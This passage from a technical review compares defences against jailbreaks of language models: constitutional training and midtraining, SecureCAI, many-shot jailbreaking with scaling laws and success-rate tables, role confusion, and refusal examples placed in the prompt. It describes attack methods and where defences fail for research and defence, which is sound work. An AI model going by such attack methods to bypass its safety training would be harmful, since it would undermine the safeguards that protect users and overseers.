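So good conduct can carry over to situations unlike the training examples. But these tests put an AI agent in situations where it might misbehave on its own initiative, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to make it misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues included harmful requests and jailbreak attempts in some of their reinforcement learning, but the result they report for that experiment is again the honeypot score. They also think training directly on a specific jailbreak is a sensible way to fix a weakness to it. *Constitutional adapters* applies Kutasov and colleagues' document method to jailbreaks because training on known jailbreaks had generalised poorly to new ones.

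Other groups have studied the same idea under the name "midtraining", since the documents come between pretraining and chat training. One version, model spec midtraining (May 2026), uses documents about a model's intended behaviour to influence what it learns from later examples. The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes another version, constitutional midtraining (July 2026), as an alternative to leaving safety training until the end. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and notes that constitutional midtraining helped in several settings but had weaker effects when the model had to resist active pressure. This is a discouraging sign for resistance to jailbreaks, which are a form of active pressure, although the study concerned alignment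 more broadly.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested models on multiple-choice questions, chats and tasks that required them to act. Baines and colleagues report that the effects of midtraining in that study tended to disappear after the models learned to reason, and that realistic chats and tasks showed no clear improvement. None of these midtraining results measures how often jailbreaks succeed.

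Baines and colleagues then ran their own stress test, in an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair assignment rules. Next, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter favoured the cheapest crew. When the charter later favoured a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter.

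The model could still recite the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the rules about as often as before. A developer who checked the training by asking the model about its principles would have noticed nothing wrong. The same could happen with a safety constitution if later training data contained a few replies that break it.

In a further experiment, Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules during fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the documents. The model followed the two undemonstrated rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model trained without documents about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both the trained and the control models learned the demonstrated rules fully, so demonstrations alone were enough for those rules. The experiments used few model families and mostly one training run per condition,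 and the researchers acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. Still, if an undemonstrated rule about assigning crews carries over only partly, a developer shouldn't assume that a principle against harmful help will carry over to an unfamiliar jailbreak.

Training can also combine documents with demonstrations. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies what happens when later training rewards misbehaviour, first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on documents about a constitution. The model then answered questions with the constitution in its prompt. The researchers kept the answers that followed the constitution and trained the model on them with the constitution removed from the prompt. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a Claude model scored each answer against the constitution. This pipeline is a useful template for developers because it keeps the 2022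 idea of using a model to enforce written rules and adds documents that explain those rules.

### Small models and direct requests

Zhang's study gives the clearest figures for plain harmful requests. Zhang started with the base version of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on an ordinary instruction dataset to make it answer questions. Zhang then trained it on 10,000 harmful questions paired with revised replies, followed by DPO on 5,000 pairs of replies that GPT-4o had compared. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell by 29 percentage points, from 71% to 42%. The abstract reports this as a relative reduction of 40.8%.

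In the abstract, Zhang also attributes this result to MT-Bench, but the paper used that test to measure helpfulness. MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks, each with a follow-up question. The model's average score fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46, with a drop of 3% on first answers and 19% on second answers. Zhang suggests that the score fell because the model was declining toxic questions, but MT-Bench contains few if any of those. A more likely cause is a form of model collapse that Zhang also found, in which the model repeated polite closing lines over and over. It had apparently learned to repeat itself from the revised replies in the training data, many of which ended with strings of repeated emojis.

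A success rate of 42% is still very high for requests with no disguise. The starting model had no safety training, so the result shows that constitutional training can give an unprotected small model some protection. It doesn't show how much the training would add to a commercial model that already refuses most direct requests. Zhang doesn't name the judge or say how many requests or tries the test used. Zhang also doesn't compare the model with one trained on simple refusals, which might have done as well. One run with noisy training data is weak evidence for Zhang's conclusion that self-improvement may only emerge in larger models. The obvious next test would be to clean the replies before training, as Zhang proposes.

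Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested whether small models can criticise and revise their own replies, the step before fine-tuning in constitutional training. They suppressed refusals in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing one direction from the models' internal activations. Each model answered 90 HarmBench requests, 15 from each of six categories, then criticised and rewrote its answers. The researchers did no fine-tuning, so the study did not test a trained defence.

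The two models based on Llama improved most. The one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Each category had only 15 requests, though, so the 95% confidence interval for a harmful-revision rate of zero extends to about 20%. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved little. Their critiques often failed to identify harmful replies, and some suggested ways to improve those replies. Llama 3.1's critiques usually identified the problem, but its revisions often just added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

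Architecture may not be the main reason for these differences, because the procedure that suppressed refusals damaged some models more than others. On a test of everyday moral judgements, Qwen 2.5 fell from 74% to 54%, close to guessing, while Llama 3.1 barely changed. Qwen 2.5 still recognised many harms in a multiple-choice test, so it kept some of the knowledge but didn't use it when writing a criticism.

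Developers should check the revisions before training on them, because a revision that keeps the harmful content and adds a warning becomes an example of what the model should not do. A stronger model can write or filter the revisions, and a person can read a sample. Bai and colleagues could rely more on their model's own revisions because it had 52 billion parameters, but it still sometimes wrote a criticism when asked for a revision. They corrected this by putting worked examples in the prompt.

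### SecureCAI and the harder attacks

The tests by Zhang and by Chacón Menke and Phan did not use role-play, encoding or escalation. In a red-team sample from Anthropic, harmlessness training brought only a small gain. *SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. It adapts constitutional training for assistants that help security teams read logs, suspicious emails and malware. Under its principles, for example, the model should ignore commands in the material it is analysing.

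Ali and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 80.4% for a model without safety training, 40.4% with standard constitutional training and 4.3% with SecureCAI. SecureCAI's rate is 76 percentage points lower than that of the model without safety training, a relative reduction of 94.7%. Training a model to rank the system's instructions above other text did slightly better than standard constitutional training, at 36.0%.

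These averages cover six kinds of attack, and several involve instructions hidden in logs, emails or code, so much of the test concerns indirect injection. Ali and colleagues define the "direct prompt" category as direct injection, but they took its 15,670 samples from HarmBench, which tests harmful requests. It is therefore unclear whether the fall in this category, from 91.6% to 4.9%, reflects resistance to direct injection, to plain harmful requests or to both.

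They also tested four kinds of attack that they had kept out of the training data, with 5,000 samples of each:

| Unseen attack | Success with standard constitutional training | Success with SecureCAI |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn manipulation | 52.3% | 7.8% |
| Encoded input | 44.7% | 6.2% |
| Harmful meaning disguised in other wording | 48.1% | 8.4% |
| Role-play | 56.8% | 9.1% |
| Average | 50.5% | 7.9% |

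If these figures are right, standard constitutional training leaves a model open to about half of the harder attacks, and a more specialised version stops most of them. But the table has no column for the undefended model, so it doesn't show how much standard training helped. Ali and colleagues also don't say how many turns the multi-turn attacker had or how many tries each attack got. With 5,000 samples per row, chance is a minor concern compared with how they built and ran the test.

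The paper does not name the base model or the judge. It gives 51,750 as both the number of preference pairs used in training and the number of attacks in the main test. If these are the same attacks, the fall to 4.3% could partly reflect memorisation. The unseen attacks would avoid that problem, but nobody can check those results without the data or the name of the judge. The results come from the developers' own tests, and the paper reports no independent replication.

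SecureCAI's printed loss formula would also work against its "unlearning" step, which is meant to make known unsafe replies less likely. The formula subtracts the average log-probability of those replies, so minimising the loss would make them more likely. The surrounding text describes the aim correctly and this may just be a misprint, but someone trying to reproduce the method would have to guess what the researchers ran.

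Ali and colleagues also report that the model's adherence to its constitution stays above 0.92 even under the strongest attacks. They calculate this score by converting replies and principles into numerical vectors and measuring how similar the vectors are. A reply could resemble the language of a principle while breaking it, so a high score is weak evidence that the model behaves well. They also used the score to decide which replies the model should prefer in training, so training directly rewards high scores.

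Ali and colleagues report that SecureCAI raised accuracy on 15,000 harmless samples from 91.5% to 95.1%, and they credit a part of the training loss that rewards good analysis. Li and colleagues found the opposite with StruQ and SecAlign, two other defences that use fine-tuning against injection. When they gave Llama 3 two harmless exam questions in one prompt, the undefended model refused the second question 4% of the time, the version with SecAlign 34% and the version with StruQ 90%. Both defences had apparently learned to treat text late in a prompt as an attack. Li and colleagues also found that inserting a single word common in attacks, such as "sudo", could raise refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%. Security logs are full of such words, so SecureCAI should be tested on harmless logs that contain them.

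The contribution of constitutional training to the 4.3% is also uncertain, because SecureCAI cleans its inputs before the model sees them. The reported attack success rate rises to 9.2% without that step and to 18.9% without the security-specific principles, the largest increase from removing any single component. With only the first stage of constitutional training, it is 24.6%. These comparisons suggest that principles written for a particular threat help more than general ones. That is plausible, and another team could easily test it on a named model with a public set of attacks. Until someone does, neither 4.3% nor 7.9% is a reliable estimate of what constitutional training can achieve.

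## How harmful examples in the prompt weaken refusals

Constitutional training sets a model's weights before anyone uses it, but the model can still pick up new behaviour from a prompt. If a prompt lists ten English words with their French translations and ends with an eleventh English word, the model will usually supply the French without being told to translate. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, and the new behaviour lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. Developers want to keep this ability because it lets users teach a model a new task without training it.

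An attacker can use the same ability to teach a model to comply. In the detective novel example, a user might paste in an invented transcript in which an assistant gives away the endings of a hundred other novels, then ask for the ending of this one. Many-shot jailbreaking does the same with harmful requests. It became practical as developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic put the typical window at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023. By April 2024, some models could process a million or more.

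### Success rises with the number of examples

Anthropic tested the attack in 2024, mainly on Claude 2.0, using model-written questions that broke AI companies' usage policies. Claude 2.0 also classified the replies as harmful or harmless, with about a dozen labelled examples in its prompt, and was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled replies. The table shows the share of questions that got a harmful reply.

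| Examples in the prompt | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A test that stopped at eight examples would have shown almost no problem. The rates were still rising at 205 examples, so the table doesn't show how high they could go.

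The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all of them give the undesirable answer to yes/no questions about psychopathic traits. This is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because agreeing with a psychopathic statement doesn't help anyone cause harm.

An attack can work even when its examples are on different topics from the final question. When the final question was about deception, examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples about deception, but examples about discrimination alone failed. In most categories, mismatched examples succeeded less often than matching ones, but their success rate still rose as more were added. A filter that looks for repeated questions on one topic would therefore miss some of these attacks.

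### Intercept and slope

Success rates are a poor guide when an attack almost never works, because a rate of 0% doesn't show how close the model is to complying. Anthropic therefore also measured the probability P that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, and reported it as a negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is −ln P. A probability of 1% gives an NLL of 4.6, 50% gives 0.69 and 100% gives zero, so a lower NLL means a more successful attack.

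Averaged over many requests, the NLL followed a power law:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

Here *n* is the number of examples, *K* is a floor that the NLL approaches as *n* grows, and *C* and *α* are positive constants. If *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

log NLL = log C − α log n

This has the same form as the law for repeated attempts, with the number of examples in place of the number of attempts. The intercept, log *C*, is the line's height at one example and reflects the model's initial resistance. The exponent *α* is the line's steepness and reflects how fast that resistance falls as examples are added.

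The table below uses invented values to compare two ways of improving a model. It shows the probability of one short harmful reply, with *K* set to zero.

| Examples | Original model (C = 8, α = 0.5) | Higher intercept (C = 16, α = 0.5) | Flatter slope (C = 8, α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

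Doubling *C* only makes the attacker use four times as many examples, even though the higher intercept looks like an enormous improvement with one example. The attacker can get back to 37% with 256 examples instead of 64, and back to 61% with 1,024 instead of 256. In general, multiplying *C* by *m* multiplies the number of examples needed by *m*^(1/α).

The flatter slope doesn't change the probability with one example, but it means the attacker needs 4,096 examples to reach 37%. Raising *K* would cap the probability, which could never exceed 14% with *K* at 2.

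These probabilities differ from attack success rates because a model can word the same harmful help in many ways. The probability of one exact reply may therefore be tiny even when the attack nearly always works. The NLL helps show how resistance changes, but researchers still need to generate replies and judge them to measure how often an attack succeeds.

Anthropic found similar power laws on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, including trivia and logic tests. Many-shot jailbreaking therefore looks like normal in-context learning with harmful content, which makes it hard to remove without also damaging the model's useful ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes on many tasks and needed fewer examples.

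### Safety training delayed the attack

Anthropic then followed the line through ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, so harmful replies became less likely when there were few examples. Neither reduced the exponent. (One caption in the paper says the intercept fell, but the main text makes clear that it rose.)

Training against the attack itself did no better. The researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten harmful examples, then tested it with up to thirty. They also tried reinforcement learning on such prompts with a smaller version of Claude 2.0. In both cases the intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same. Training on longer attacks might still help, since the test prompts were up to three times as long as the training prompts.

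After enough fine-tuning, examples of good behaviour in the prompt also stopped making good behaviour more likely, because the model had already learned to reply that way. Adding refusals to the prompt of such a model may therefore have little effect.

A higher intercept alone may protect a model with a short context window, because the attacker can't fit enough harmful examples in the prompt. But attackers can lower the intercept again. When Anthropic combined many-shot jailbreaking with the agreeable-opening attack, harmful replies became more likely at every prompt length it tested.

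### Adding warnings to the prompt

The best result in Anthropic's paper came from changing the prompt instead of the model. Adding a warning about jailbreaks before and after the incoming text cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusal at the start reduced it only to 54%.

Both figures are for the deception category with 205 harmful examples. In the main results, the same category and number of examples gave 73%, not 61%, so the small improvement from refusal examples could partly be variation between tests. The fall to 2% is far too large to be explained that way, but it comes from one category and a fixed attack, and the researchers left the effect on harmless requests for future work. Repeating the rules around the user's text also looked effective in Deep and colleagues' test, until the attacker had hundreds of rounds to adapt. Warning texts are worth trying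 because they take little effort to add, but a developer shouldn't expect the rate to stay at 2% against an attacker who can tell they are there and adjust.

These results are from 2024, and some newer models resist the basic attack better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of about 10% on HarmBench for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The attack succeeded much more often on two smaller open models, at 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The main table gives these as results with 32 examples, but elsewhere the paper gives 63.5% as Llama's rate with 64 examples and 39.5% as Qwen's with 256, so the number of examples is uncertain. With 256 examples, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were only 10.7% and 12.1%.

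Claude 2.0's rates with 205 examples were 39% to 73%, though that test used different questions and a different judge. The larger models have probably improved, but 10% is still high if an attacker can retry. None of these models is a current flagship.

### Fine-tuning can flatten the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), whose second author worked on Anthropic's paper, also challenges the claim that fine-tuning changes only the intercept. The study combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation, in which the developer strips the official role tags out of anything a user types, so the attacker has to invent substitute tags for the fake conversation.

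The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and about 4,000 training examples. Some examples were many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of these attacks used the official tags and half used invented ones. The other examples were normal conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's conversational behavior and in-context learning. Three of the four test sets contained harmful questions, and the fourth contained prompts whose examples taught the model to insult the user. The training data included other items from the first harmful-question set and from the insult set.

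The next table shows how much the logarithm of the NLL changed each time the number of examples doubled. A negative value means extra examples still helped the attacker.

| Test set | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
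| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

After fine-tuning, adding examples no longer helped the attacker on three of the sets. Ackerman and Panickssery also tested the model's replies with 100 attacks per set, each with as many examples as would reliably fit, and had two language models judge the results. Without any defence, the judges rated 3% to 4% of replies appropriate in the insult test and 54% to 79% in the three harmful sets. After fine-tuning, they rated at least 96% appropriate in every set.

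Sanitisation alone stopped nearly all the attacks in the three harmful sets, but not the insults. This result may not hold for stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model couldn't interpret the invented tags. When Anthropic changed the tags on Claude 2.0, the attack seemed to become more effective, perhaps because safety training had not covered that format. Sanitisation is still worth doing, but it is safer to assume that a capable model will identify the intended speaker.

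Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anthropic failed because their training data included attacks with invented tags. Without those, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Attack length is another likely reason. Their training attacks contained between 8 and 65 examples and their test attacks up to 48, so the model was trained on attacks at least as long as any in the test. Anthropic trained on attacks with ten examples and tested on attacks with thirty. Neither study shows that a model trained on short attacks will resist much longer ones.

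The slope for the first harmful set stayed negative, which gives some reason for concern. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on that set at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times as many tokens as this model can process, but only about 3% of a million-token window.

Fine-tuning had only small drawbacks. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench, without becoming more willing to answer harmful ones. It did as well as before on a puzzle it could solve only by learning from examples, and its MT-Bench score slipped from 7.85 to 7.73, which could easily be chance. The clearest decline was in long, harmless conversations, where the judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%. The fine-tuned model's replies were acceptable but explained less. The researchers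 expect that more varied harmless training data would fix this.

They also found that training the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful replies as well as its own refusals flattened the slopes very effectively. They dropped this variant as too dangerous because the model might have learned to behave like the fake assistant.

### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

A prompt with a hundred harmful examples can succeed as a jailbreak when one with five fails. One proposed explanation is that putting harmful examples in the prompt has much the same effect as briefly fine-tuning the model on them. Chen and colleagues support this with measurements and a mathematical argument.

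They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the model's internal activations at the last token. They plotted these on two axes chosen to capture most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the request's activations fell among those of the harmful prompts, which the model refuses. Each increase in the number of examples moved the request closer to the harmless prompts, and with 16 it fell among them. This happened in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

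The pattern fits the proposal, but it also fits other explanations. For example, activations might drift in a similar way after any long run of cooperative answers, harmful or not. Repeating the test with harmless examples of the same length would show how much of the drift comes from the harmful content.

The mathematical argument starts from the fact that a change to a layer's input can be rewritten as a change to its weights. Suppose the layer multiplies its input *A* by a weight matrix *W*, and the examples change that input by Δ*A*. Then

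W(A + ΔA) = (W + ΔW)A, where ΔW = (W ΔA)Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

So the layer behaves as if the examples had changed its weights instead of its input. This equivalence is exact, but it holds for any text in the prompt, including harmless text. It doesn't show that training on the harmful answers would change the weights in the same way.

To make that connection, Chen and colleagues consider a small step of real fine-tuning on *N* harmful examples. If *Z* is the model's activation for the final request, θ its weights, η the step size and Lᵢ the training loss on example *i*, the step changes the activation by approximately

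ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z · ∇Lᵢ

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of a small change in the weights as proportional to the change. Each example then contributes its own shift, and similar examples shift the model in similar directions. But the formula describes the effect of fine-tuning on the examples. Chen and colleagues assume that reading them in the prompt has the same effect, based on earlier theoretical work on in-context learning.

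The formula also divides by *N*, so it gives the average push. With a fixed step size, a hundred similar examples would move the activation about as far as five. The formula can explain why the attack gets stronger with more examples only if the step size also grows, and nothing in the formula makes it grow.

For now, temporary fine-tuning is a good analogy for how harmful examples in a prompt affect a model, and some evidence supports it. Researchers could test it directly by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same examples and checking whether its activations move in the same direction as they do when the examples are in the prompt. The analogy inspired a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one refusal example after the user's request.

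### Misjudging who wrote the text

Another proposal is that the model mistakes the attacker's invented replies for its own earlier ones. If it appears to have answered a hundred harmful questions, it would be less likely to refuse the next. This would be an example of what Ye and colleagues call role confusion, in which a model judges who wrote a passage by how it sounds.

To measure role confusion, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations. They wrapped the same web text in different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to a conversation that included the model's private reasoning. The probes gave the reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own, both with the correct tags and with the whole conversation inside the user's tags.

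Role confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 626 attempts that gave the model fake reasoning, the success rate was 9% for the passages that registered least as the model's own reasoning and 90% for those that registered most. Rewriting the fake reasoning in a neutral style, with the same argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that style has a causal effect on whether an attack works.

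But these attacks did not use many examples. Ye and colleagues group many-shot jailbreaking with attacks that fake the assistant's past replies, and leave open whether role confusion explains other families of attack. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's study of how Claude processed substitute role tags. As the examples accumulated, Claude's internal representations of the substitutes became more like those of the real user and assistant tags. The model seems to learn from the prompt which invented speaker plays the assistant.

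If the model is confused about who wrote which text, clearer labels, such as role embeddings, should help. Ordinary tags mark only the beginning and end of a message. With role embeddings, the developer also labels every token, by adding one fixed vector to the model's internal representation of each user token and a different one to that of each assistant token. An attacker who can only type text can't change these vectors.

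Ackerman and Panickssery tried many ways of adding vectors that mark who wrote the tokens, varying the vectors, their strengths and the layers, but none reliably beat fine-tuning alone. In one experiment the model learned to identify the assistant's tokens perfectly from their vectors, but it became no more resistant to many-shot attacks. This suggests that a model can reliably identify who wrote a token without that affecting whether it refuses. However, they added the vectors to a finished chat model, and a model that had them from the start of chat training might make better use of them.

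Role confusion can't be the whole explanation, because in-context learning doesn't depend on it. In Ackerman and Panickssery's puzzle, the model learned from examples that were all clearly part of the user's message. Role confusion and in-context learning may be parts of the same process, in which role confusion makes the fake replies more persuasive and in-context learning adds up their effect. Ye and colleagues' probes could test whether role confusion drives many-shot jailbreaking. If it does, the probes should identify the fake replies more strongly as the assistant's own as their number grows, and the prompts with the strongest readings should succeed most often.

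## Refusal examples in the prompt as a defence

Developers can also use in-context learning to defend a model. If a hundred examples of an assistant complying make a model more likely to comply, a few examples of an assistant refusing might make it more likely to refuse. In-context defence is the simplest version of this idea. It adds only a little text to the prompt and requires no training or access to the model's weights.

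### The original method and its results

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* describes a defence in which the developer puts *k* plain harmful requests, each followed by a safety-trained model's refusal, before every user message, formatted as earlier turns of the conversation. A bookshop's assistant, for example, could start every conversation with two invented exchanges in which a reader asks how a novel ends and the assistant declines to say. The developer prepares the pairs once and reuses them for every user.

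The researchers tested prompts with only one or two refusal examples, using requests from AdvBench and four models that are now old: Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen 7B and GPT-4. A refusal-phrase search and the HarmBench classifier scored the replies, and a person decided when the two disagreed. The table gives the average success rate across models.

| Attack | No examples | One refusal | Two refusals |
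|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-looking suffix found on other models | 29% | 9% | 6% |
| Request reworded repeatedly by a second model | 37% | 22% | 16% |
| Suffix found by searching against the defended model | 65% | 48% | 40% |
| Readable prompt found by searching against the defended model | 67% | 56% | 44% |

The last two rows leave out GPT-4 because those attacks need access to the model's internals.

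The first and third rows report the same kind of attack, but only in the third did the researchers search for new suffixes with the refusals in place. On Vicuna, two refusals cut the success rate of ready-made suffixes from 60% to 4%, but cut that of the new suffixes only from 95% to 75%. Few papers on prompt defences include an adaptive test, so the researchers deserve credit for showing their method's weakness. Their search ran for 100 steps, and a longer one might have found more successful suffixes.

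The refusal examples and the test requests also both came from AdvBench. Many requests in AdvBench are very similar, so some of the examples may have closely resembled the test requests.

The paper offers a theory of why one or two examples could be enough. It treats the model's output as a mixture of harmful and safe text, with a small starting weight λ on the harmful part. Each refusal in the prompt is evidence for the safe part, and each harmful example is evidence for the harmful part. The paper derives bounds, but the idea is easier to see if every example carries the same amount of evidence, Δ. With *n* harmful examples and *k* refusals, the odds of a harmful reply are then

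λ / (1 − λ) × e^(Δ(n − k))

Suppose λ is 1% and Δ is 1. Five harmful examples raise the chance of a harmful reply from 1% to 60%, and two refusals bring it back down to 17%. Against ten harmful examples, the same two refusals lower the chance only from 99.6% to 97%. Each refusal cancels one harmful example, so the developer needs as many refusals as the attacker has harmful examples to keep the chance at 1%.

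In tests on Vicuna, two refusal examples in the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 8% to 1% against one harmful example, from 45% to 36% against five, and from 87% to 56% against ten. As the theory predicts, the attacker could overcome the refusals by adding harmful examples. But the refusals lowered the success rate more against ten harmful examples than against five, which the simple formula doesn't explain.

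Those results all concern disguised or manipulated requests. Zhang and colleagues tested in-context defence on six open models with plain harmful questions from XSTest, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The defence barely changed the average share of questions the models answered, which was 18.5% without it and 18.1% with it. The rate fell on three models and rose on the other three, with the largest rise on Mistral 7B, from 28% to 35%. With only 200 harmful questions, even that rise could be chance. A high refusal rate before the defence was added doesn't fully explain the lack of an effect, because the models still answered enough questions to leave plenty of room for improvement.

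### Matching the examples to the attack

The original recipe produces examples of the model refusing direct requests. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried using examples of it refusing the jailbreak itself. Some of them also worked on the original in-context defence, but they are a different team from the one behind SafeEnd.

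The first jailbreak tested persuades the model to answer everything as long as it adds a warning. Without a defence, it succeeded 53.4% of the time on average across Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Adding fixed refusals of plain requests to the prompt lowered this average to 40.6%, although it slightly raised the success rate on Qwen. Refusals of a different jailbreak did no better, with an average of 42.5%.

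Refusals of the same jailbreak worked much better. In this preliminary study, which covered three jailbreaks, four matching examples brought average success below 10%.

A developer can't know which jailbreak the next message will contain, so Safety Context Retrieval looks for suitable examples each time:

1. The developer stores 50,000 plain harmful requests, each with a refusal.
2. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer applies it to a batch of harmful requests, pairs the results with refusals and adds them to the store. The tests used 100 for each new jailbreak.
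3. For each user message, a second model finds the four most similar requests in the store.
4. The system puts those four requests and their refusals before the message, along with a general instruction to answer safely.

For two of the three new jailbreaks, nearly all the examples the search retrieved were of the right kind, even with only 8 to 16 examples of each in the store. The search was less accurate for the third, translated requests, partly because the store already contained other multilingual prompts.

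The next table gives average success rates on the same three models, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. In the first four rows, the store contained only plain requests. In the last three, it also contained examples of the attack.

| Attack | No defence | Safety instruction only | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix found on other models | 34.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
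| 50 harmful examples | 45.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| Repeated rewording | 33.3% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| Rewording with several branches | 29.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation into a less common language | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Answering with a warning | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Request hidden in code or a table | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieval had the lowest rate in every row, but the full system doesn't clearly match the preliminary figure of below 10%. Its average over the three new jailbreaks was 10.0%, which includes the translation attack that rarely worked even without the defence. In a separate test on the other two jailbreaks, the average rate with four examples was 16.2%.

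Some of the gain may also come from the instruction, since a safety instruction alone did about as well as fixed refusals against most of these attacks. The paper doesn't test the retrieved refusals without the instruction, so the contribution of the matching is unknown. In the first four rows, retrieval beat fixed refusals even though the store held no examples of those attacks. This suggests that topic matters as well as disguise, but the instruction could explain part of that advantage too.

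The method's main limitation is that someone has to notice a jailbreak before the store can include it. Until then, the search returns whichever stored examples look most similar to the user's message, and these may be no better than a fixed set. Chen, Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that the search can pick poor examples when a prompt is complex or ambiguous. An attacker who knew about the store could try to write such prompts, but the paper doesn't test this.

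### Putting the refusal after the request

SafeEnd, the defence that Chen and colleagues based on their comparison between harmful examples and fine-tuning, adds the same refusal example to every message. The 16-word example consists of a question about getting round security checks and a two-sentence refusal. The developer puts it after any harmful examples and the user's request, so it is the last thing the model reads before replying.

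Chen and colleagues compared SafeEnd with in-context defence using ten refusals. They ran four attacks on each model: many-shot jailbreaking, a strengthened version of it, and two multi-turn attacks. They ran each attack once with requests from HarmBench and once with requests from AdvBench. The table gives the average of the eight resulting success rates, with Llama Guard 3 as judge.

| Model | No defence | Ten refusals | SafeEnd |
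|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 66.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.2% | 38.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 45.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 38.7% | 2.1% |

The paper's text puts SafeEnd's average on Llama at 2.8%, but the eight figures in its own table average 2.3%.

Adding ten refusals to the prompt helped a little on the two small models and hardly at all on the larger ones. On GPT-4o, they lowered the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench from 10.2% to 9.7%. SafeEnd lowered it to 4.5%, a useful improvement but much smaller than the average suggests. Most of SafeEnd's advantage on GPT-4o comes from the multi-turn attacks, where the reported success rates fall from between 46% and 100% to zero.

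The researchers also tried the single refusal at different positions in the prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, with Crescendo as the escalation attack. The row for ten refusals comes from the main comparison.

| Refusals in the prompt | Many-shot, HarmBench | Escalation, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Escalation, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 86.2% |
| One at the start | 58.0% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
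| Ten, as in-context defence | 55.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| One in the middle | 42.5% | 55.8% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| One after the request | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

In these results, the position of refusal examples mattered far more than their number. Increasing the number of refusals at the start from one to ten gained between 3 and 5.5 points, while moving a single refusal from the start to the end gained between 54 and 80 points.

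The formula behind in-context defence depends only on the number of examples of each kind, so a refusal at the start of the prompt should work as well as one in the middle. This conflicts with the measured difference of 15 to 18 points between the two positions.

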